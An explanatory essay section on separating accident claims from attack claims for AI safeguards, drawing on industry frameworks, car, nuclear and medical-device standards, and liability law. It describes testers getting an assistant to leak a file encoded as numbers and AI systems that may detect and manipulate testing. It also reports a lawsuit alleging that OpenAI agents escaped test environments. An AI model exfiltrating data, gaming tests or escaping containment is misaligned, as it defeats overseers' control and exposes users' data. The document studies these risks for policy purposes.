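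> To test the assistant against attacks, three experienced testers tried to extract a confidential file by emailing the user. They had a copy of the assistant to practise on and could see whether version 2.1 blocked a message, but not how it worked. Each had 40 hours and $500 of computing. The first success came after 31 hours, when one tester got the assistant to send the file as a list of numbers. The test did not cover dishonest employees or attackers with larger budgets.

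A company can use the first claim to forecast its losses. If the assistant accidentally leaks a file in five of every 100,000 messages without the filter, a company that sends a million messages a year should expect about 50 accidental leaks a year. With the filter, it should expect about one every three years. The company can't make a similar forecast from the second claim, because nobody knows how many competitors will spend 31 hours on an attack. An advertisement saying that the filter "stops 99.4% of leaks" would apply the accident result to attackers too.

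The claims also go out of date for different reasons. The accident claim stops applying if the company's mix of mail changes, even if the filter stays the same. The attack claim may stop applying overnight if the trick that worked for the tester appears on a forum, because other attackers can copy it in minutes. An attack claim therefore needs a date and a statement of how quickly the developer fixes known weaknesses. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard supports a narrower attack claim, since it covers only widely available techniques.

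### How older industries separate the two

Carmakers have separate standards for accidents and attacks. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers systems that have no fault but don't perform well enough, such as a working camera that fails to recognise a cyclist against a low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who trusts the system too much and stops watching the road. (AI developers usually reserve "misuse" for deliberate harm.) ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity and applies from a car's first design until it is scrapped.

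A claim under one standard can depend on work done under the other. Zhao imagines a carmaker that claims its self-driving system has a safeguard for every hazard it has identified. An attacker gets past the signature check for software updates and installs an update that changes how the car detects objects. The safety claim fails, even if the carmaker's list of accidental hazards was complete. Zhao worries that a reviewer who calls everything a "safety problem" will ask for a longer list of hazards instead of evidence that the signature check works.

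The nuclear industry has two terms that closely match the two kinds of claim. A design-basis accident is one that a plant must be built to withstand without releasing more radiation than set limits allow. The standard example is a break in the largest pipe that carries coolant to the reactor. A design-basis threat is a description of the attackers that the plant's security must be able to defeat, including their training, weapons, vehicles and any help from insiders. The operator must prepare for these attackers however unlikely an attack is.

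Neither term implies that nothing worse can happen. The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 was far higher than its designers had planned for. Governments also keep many details of the design-basis threat secret, because attackers could use them to work out how large a force they need. An AI developer that publishes "withstood 30 hours" has a milder version of this problem, and could give a regulator or a large customer more detail than it gives the public.

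The United States first relied on rules about accidents to cover attacks on medical devices as well, but later had to address cybersecurity separately. The Food and Drug Administration added guidance in 2014, and Qi and colleagues recount that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring manufacturers to consider cybersecurity. Among other things, manufacturers of connected devices must now plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses after a device goes on sale. A safety analysis completed before the sale can't replace this plan, because attackers keep looking for new weaknesses as long as hospitals use the device.

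### OpenAI's two kinds of threat

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company manages risks of severe harm, meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for "a malicious user" and "a misaligned model". For each, it lists claims that could show the risk is low enough, with examples of tests:

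| Threat | Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Users can't get dangerous help, even with jailbreaks | Red teaming, with success measured against the resources used |
| Malicious user | Monitoring stops misuse before the harm is unacceptable | How much misuse the monitors catch, and how long OpenAI takes to fix a new jailbreak |
| Malicious user | The people given access won't use it for severe harm | Gradual release to wider groups while watching for abuse |
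| Misaligned model | The model can't carry out the harm by itself | Tests of long tasks without human direction |
| Misaligned model | The model applies human values in new situations | Situations and requests that red-teamers design to make it misbehave |
| Misaligned model | The model follows instructions, "even when vague" | Large-scale use or testing in realistic settings |
| Misaligned model | Human and AI oversight catches harmful actions | Red-teamers who pose as a hostile agent or train one |
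| Misaligned model | The model lacks the access it would need | Attempts to break the restrictions, including deliberately weakened versions |

OpenAI therefore does not use "misaligned model" to mean an accident. Only the claim about following vague instructions relies mainly on a sample of realistic use, which is how a developer would measure accidents. Most of the other claims require someone to search for a failure. The framework does not cover a contract sent to the wrong Chris, because the harm is far too small.

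The 2025 version also drops a test that confused the two cases. OpenAI used to repeat its tests of dangerous abilities on the model with its safeguards on, and now calls that method "flawed". A model that refuses plain questions about a pathogen would score low for dangerous abilities, even if a user with a jailbreak could get the answers. OpenAI now measures what an attacker could extract from a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and assesses each safeguard separately.

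OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and says it will set a threshold for each one, but it gives no figures for how much a safeguard has to withstand. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, says the new version is clearly better but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair, because two developers could both follow the framework even if one's safeguards stopped an attacker for an hour and the other's for a month.

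OpenAI may also relax its safeguard requirements if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It also promises to remain more protective than the other company. A claim about safety against attackers made under the framework could therefore become weaker even if the attackers hadn't changed.

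### Anthropic's description of the attacker

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says more about who the attackers are. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, describes stronger attackers as AI systems become more capable:

- If a model could help make known chemical or biological weapons, the concern is individuals and small teams with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree.
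- If it could help develop new weapons of this kind, the concern extends to well-resourced teams, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.
- If it could automate the work of top research teams, the attackers include the most powerful states and a company's own employees, up to its chief executive.

This resembles a design-basis threat, though it doesn't specify a number of hours or attempts. For the first group, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong case that its protections are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Because of the words "reliably" and "sustainably", a developer could meet this standard even if somebody occasionally got a dangerous answer.

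Anthropic distinguishes these industry-wide recommendations from its own plans. It promises to keep its filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to block requests for help with such weapons. It also expects to meet the recommended standard, but says it can't make "guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". A separate entry on misaligned AI has a similar caveat, that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". In both cases, Anthropic is admitting that a good test result may not last if the attackers or AI systems can respond to the test.

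Earlier versions of the policy made a stronger promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic now says it can't follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may be true, but readers have to check which column of the policy a promise comes from.

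In a safeguards report from May 2025, Anthropic reasoned that people seeking help with weapons would probably need jailbreaks to get past its safeguards. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. It then listed the defences against them, including filters that work in real time and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. A reader can challenge each step of this argument, for instance by asking whether an attacker needs answers to most of the questions.

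The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also deals with misuse and misalignment separately. It sets levels of dangerous capability for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, and describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

### What governments ask for

Company policies influenced the first laws on the most capable models, and those laws now influence the policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes how developers can meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

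The new framework covers much smaller disasters than the old one. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. It has four categories, and the boundary between accidents and attacks runs through some of them:

| Category | Does it require someone who intends harm? |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Usually, since it concerns help with large-scale cyberattacks |
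| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | No, because it includes "attacks or accidents" |
| Harmful manipulation | Usually, since the examples are organised campaigns such as election interference |
| Loss of control | No, because it includes a model that acts by itself in ways that would be criminal for a person, such as theft |

OpenAI says that it records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This requirement is useful for both kinds of claim, since such a condition might be a new group of users for accidents or a newly published jailbreak for attacks. But OpenAI promises only that its safety mitigations will be "appropriate", without specifying an attacker, a time or a cost.

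The EU Code, published in July 2025, is more explicit about attackers. It calls for safety measures that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. Developers also have to specify the attackers their security is meant to keep out, which is close to writing a design-basis threat.

Guidance from the United States and Britain concentrates on deliberate misuse. NIST's draft guidance on managing misuse risk, last revised in January 2025, covers how developers should anticipate misuse, measure the risk and respond to it after release. A company could follow it without measuring how often its assistant makes mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, from February 2025, are the nearest official equivalent to the attack claim for the filter. Under these principles, developers first state what the safeguards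 must prevent and which attackers they must stop. They then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan further assessments after release, and explain why all this is enough.

None of these government texts set a minimum number of hours or dollars that an attacker must need to defeat a safeguard. A single figure would suit few cases, since ten hours of delay might be plenty for a filter against spam and far too little for one against biological weapons. But without any figure, the developer largely decides what counts as enough.

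### Can anyone judge misuse from the model alone?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of this effort is misdirected, because safety depends largely on where and how people use a model. An attacker can hide that context from the model, so developers can't rely on the model to prevent misuse. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes them comparing trying to build a model that can't be misused to trying to build a computer that "can't be used for bad things".

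A payroll department and a fraudster might both send employees an email with the same text, asking them to confirm their bank details by Friday. Even a perfect reader couldn't tell the two emails apart from the text alone. They differ in who sends them and where their links lead, which the model may never see.

This objection shows that the attack claim for a filter is incomplete, because "withstood 30 hours" covers only attackers who need the system to do something forbidden. A fraudster who needs only an ordinary email doesn't have to attack the filter, so jailbreak testing would not measure that risk. The objection is weaker against accident claims, which already have to state the conditions of use.

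*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their general rule. It argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, so developers have to decide case by case. For example, leaving dangerous material out of training changes what the model knows, regardless of who uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor do allow for "a few exceptions" to their rule.

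A developer that runs the service itself also controls a good deal outside the model. Two of OpenAI's three claims about malicious users concern monitoring and access, which don't require the model to recognise a fraudster from one email. Monitoring might show that a new account has written payroll messages for 50 unrelated companies in an afternoon, and the developer could then demand proof of identity or close the account. These defences don't apply when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, so a developer shouldn't assume that a claim about resisting attackers on its hosted service also holds for a downloadable version.

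The two sides disagree less about practice than their titles suggest, since both accept defences outside the model. An attack claim can fit both views if it specifies whether the protection is in the model, the developer's service or the victim's own systems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor examine accidents, misuse, arms races and misalignment as distinct risks.

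### Who is liable after an attack?

Qi and colleagues suggest that American courts might treat the two cases differently, though they stress that the law on AI liability is unsettled. If a company installs no guardrails and its model fails and causes real harm, a court could hold the company liable. If the company followed best practice and a user bypassed the guardrails to do harm, the user's act might break the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled best practice for stopping such attacks, which makes it harder to show that the company's defences were unreasonable.

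A deliberate attack doesn't automatically excuse the developer. In American negligence cases, a defendant may be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the crime was foreseeable and the defendant should have guarded against it. If a red-team report shows that testers found a universal jailbreak in six hours, the developer will struggle to argue that the next one was unforeseeable, though it may still be able to show that it took reasonable care. A precise attack claim could help either side, because it records both what the developer did and what it knew.

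In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a case that involves both kinds of user. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state cites a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and a man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University who allegedly used ChatGPT. The claims include negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. The argument that a user's actions broke the causal link between the product and the harm fits the shooting more naturally, because a user allegedly chose to harm others. But American courts have often treated suicide as breaking that link too, so OpenAI could also raise the argument about the teenager's death, even though no attacker was involved.

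California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in, filed on 16 November 2026, involves no outside user. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, after deliberately leaving out protections it puts in its public products. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

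OpenAI could argue that an independent attacker broke the causal link only by treating its own software as that attacker. The state describes the agents' conduct as the predictable result of OpenAI's decisions, as it might describe an industrial accident caused by poor management. But the agents searched for weaknesses as an intruder would, so evidence that the test environment was safe in ordinary use would be a poor defence, and OpenAI would need evidence that it could contain capable agents that were trying to get out.

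California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

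As part of its case, the state says OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that its monitoring was robust and its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage. OpenAI could have more easily defended a narrower statement, such as a list of which models the environment had contained, for how long, and with what tools and instructions to escape. Its staff could also have used that statement to recognize when they were about to run a test that the evidence didn't cover.
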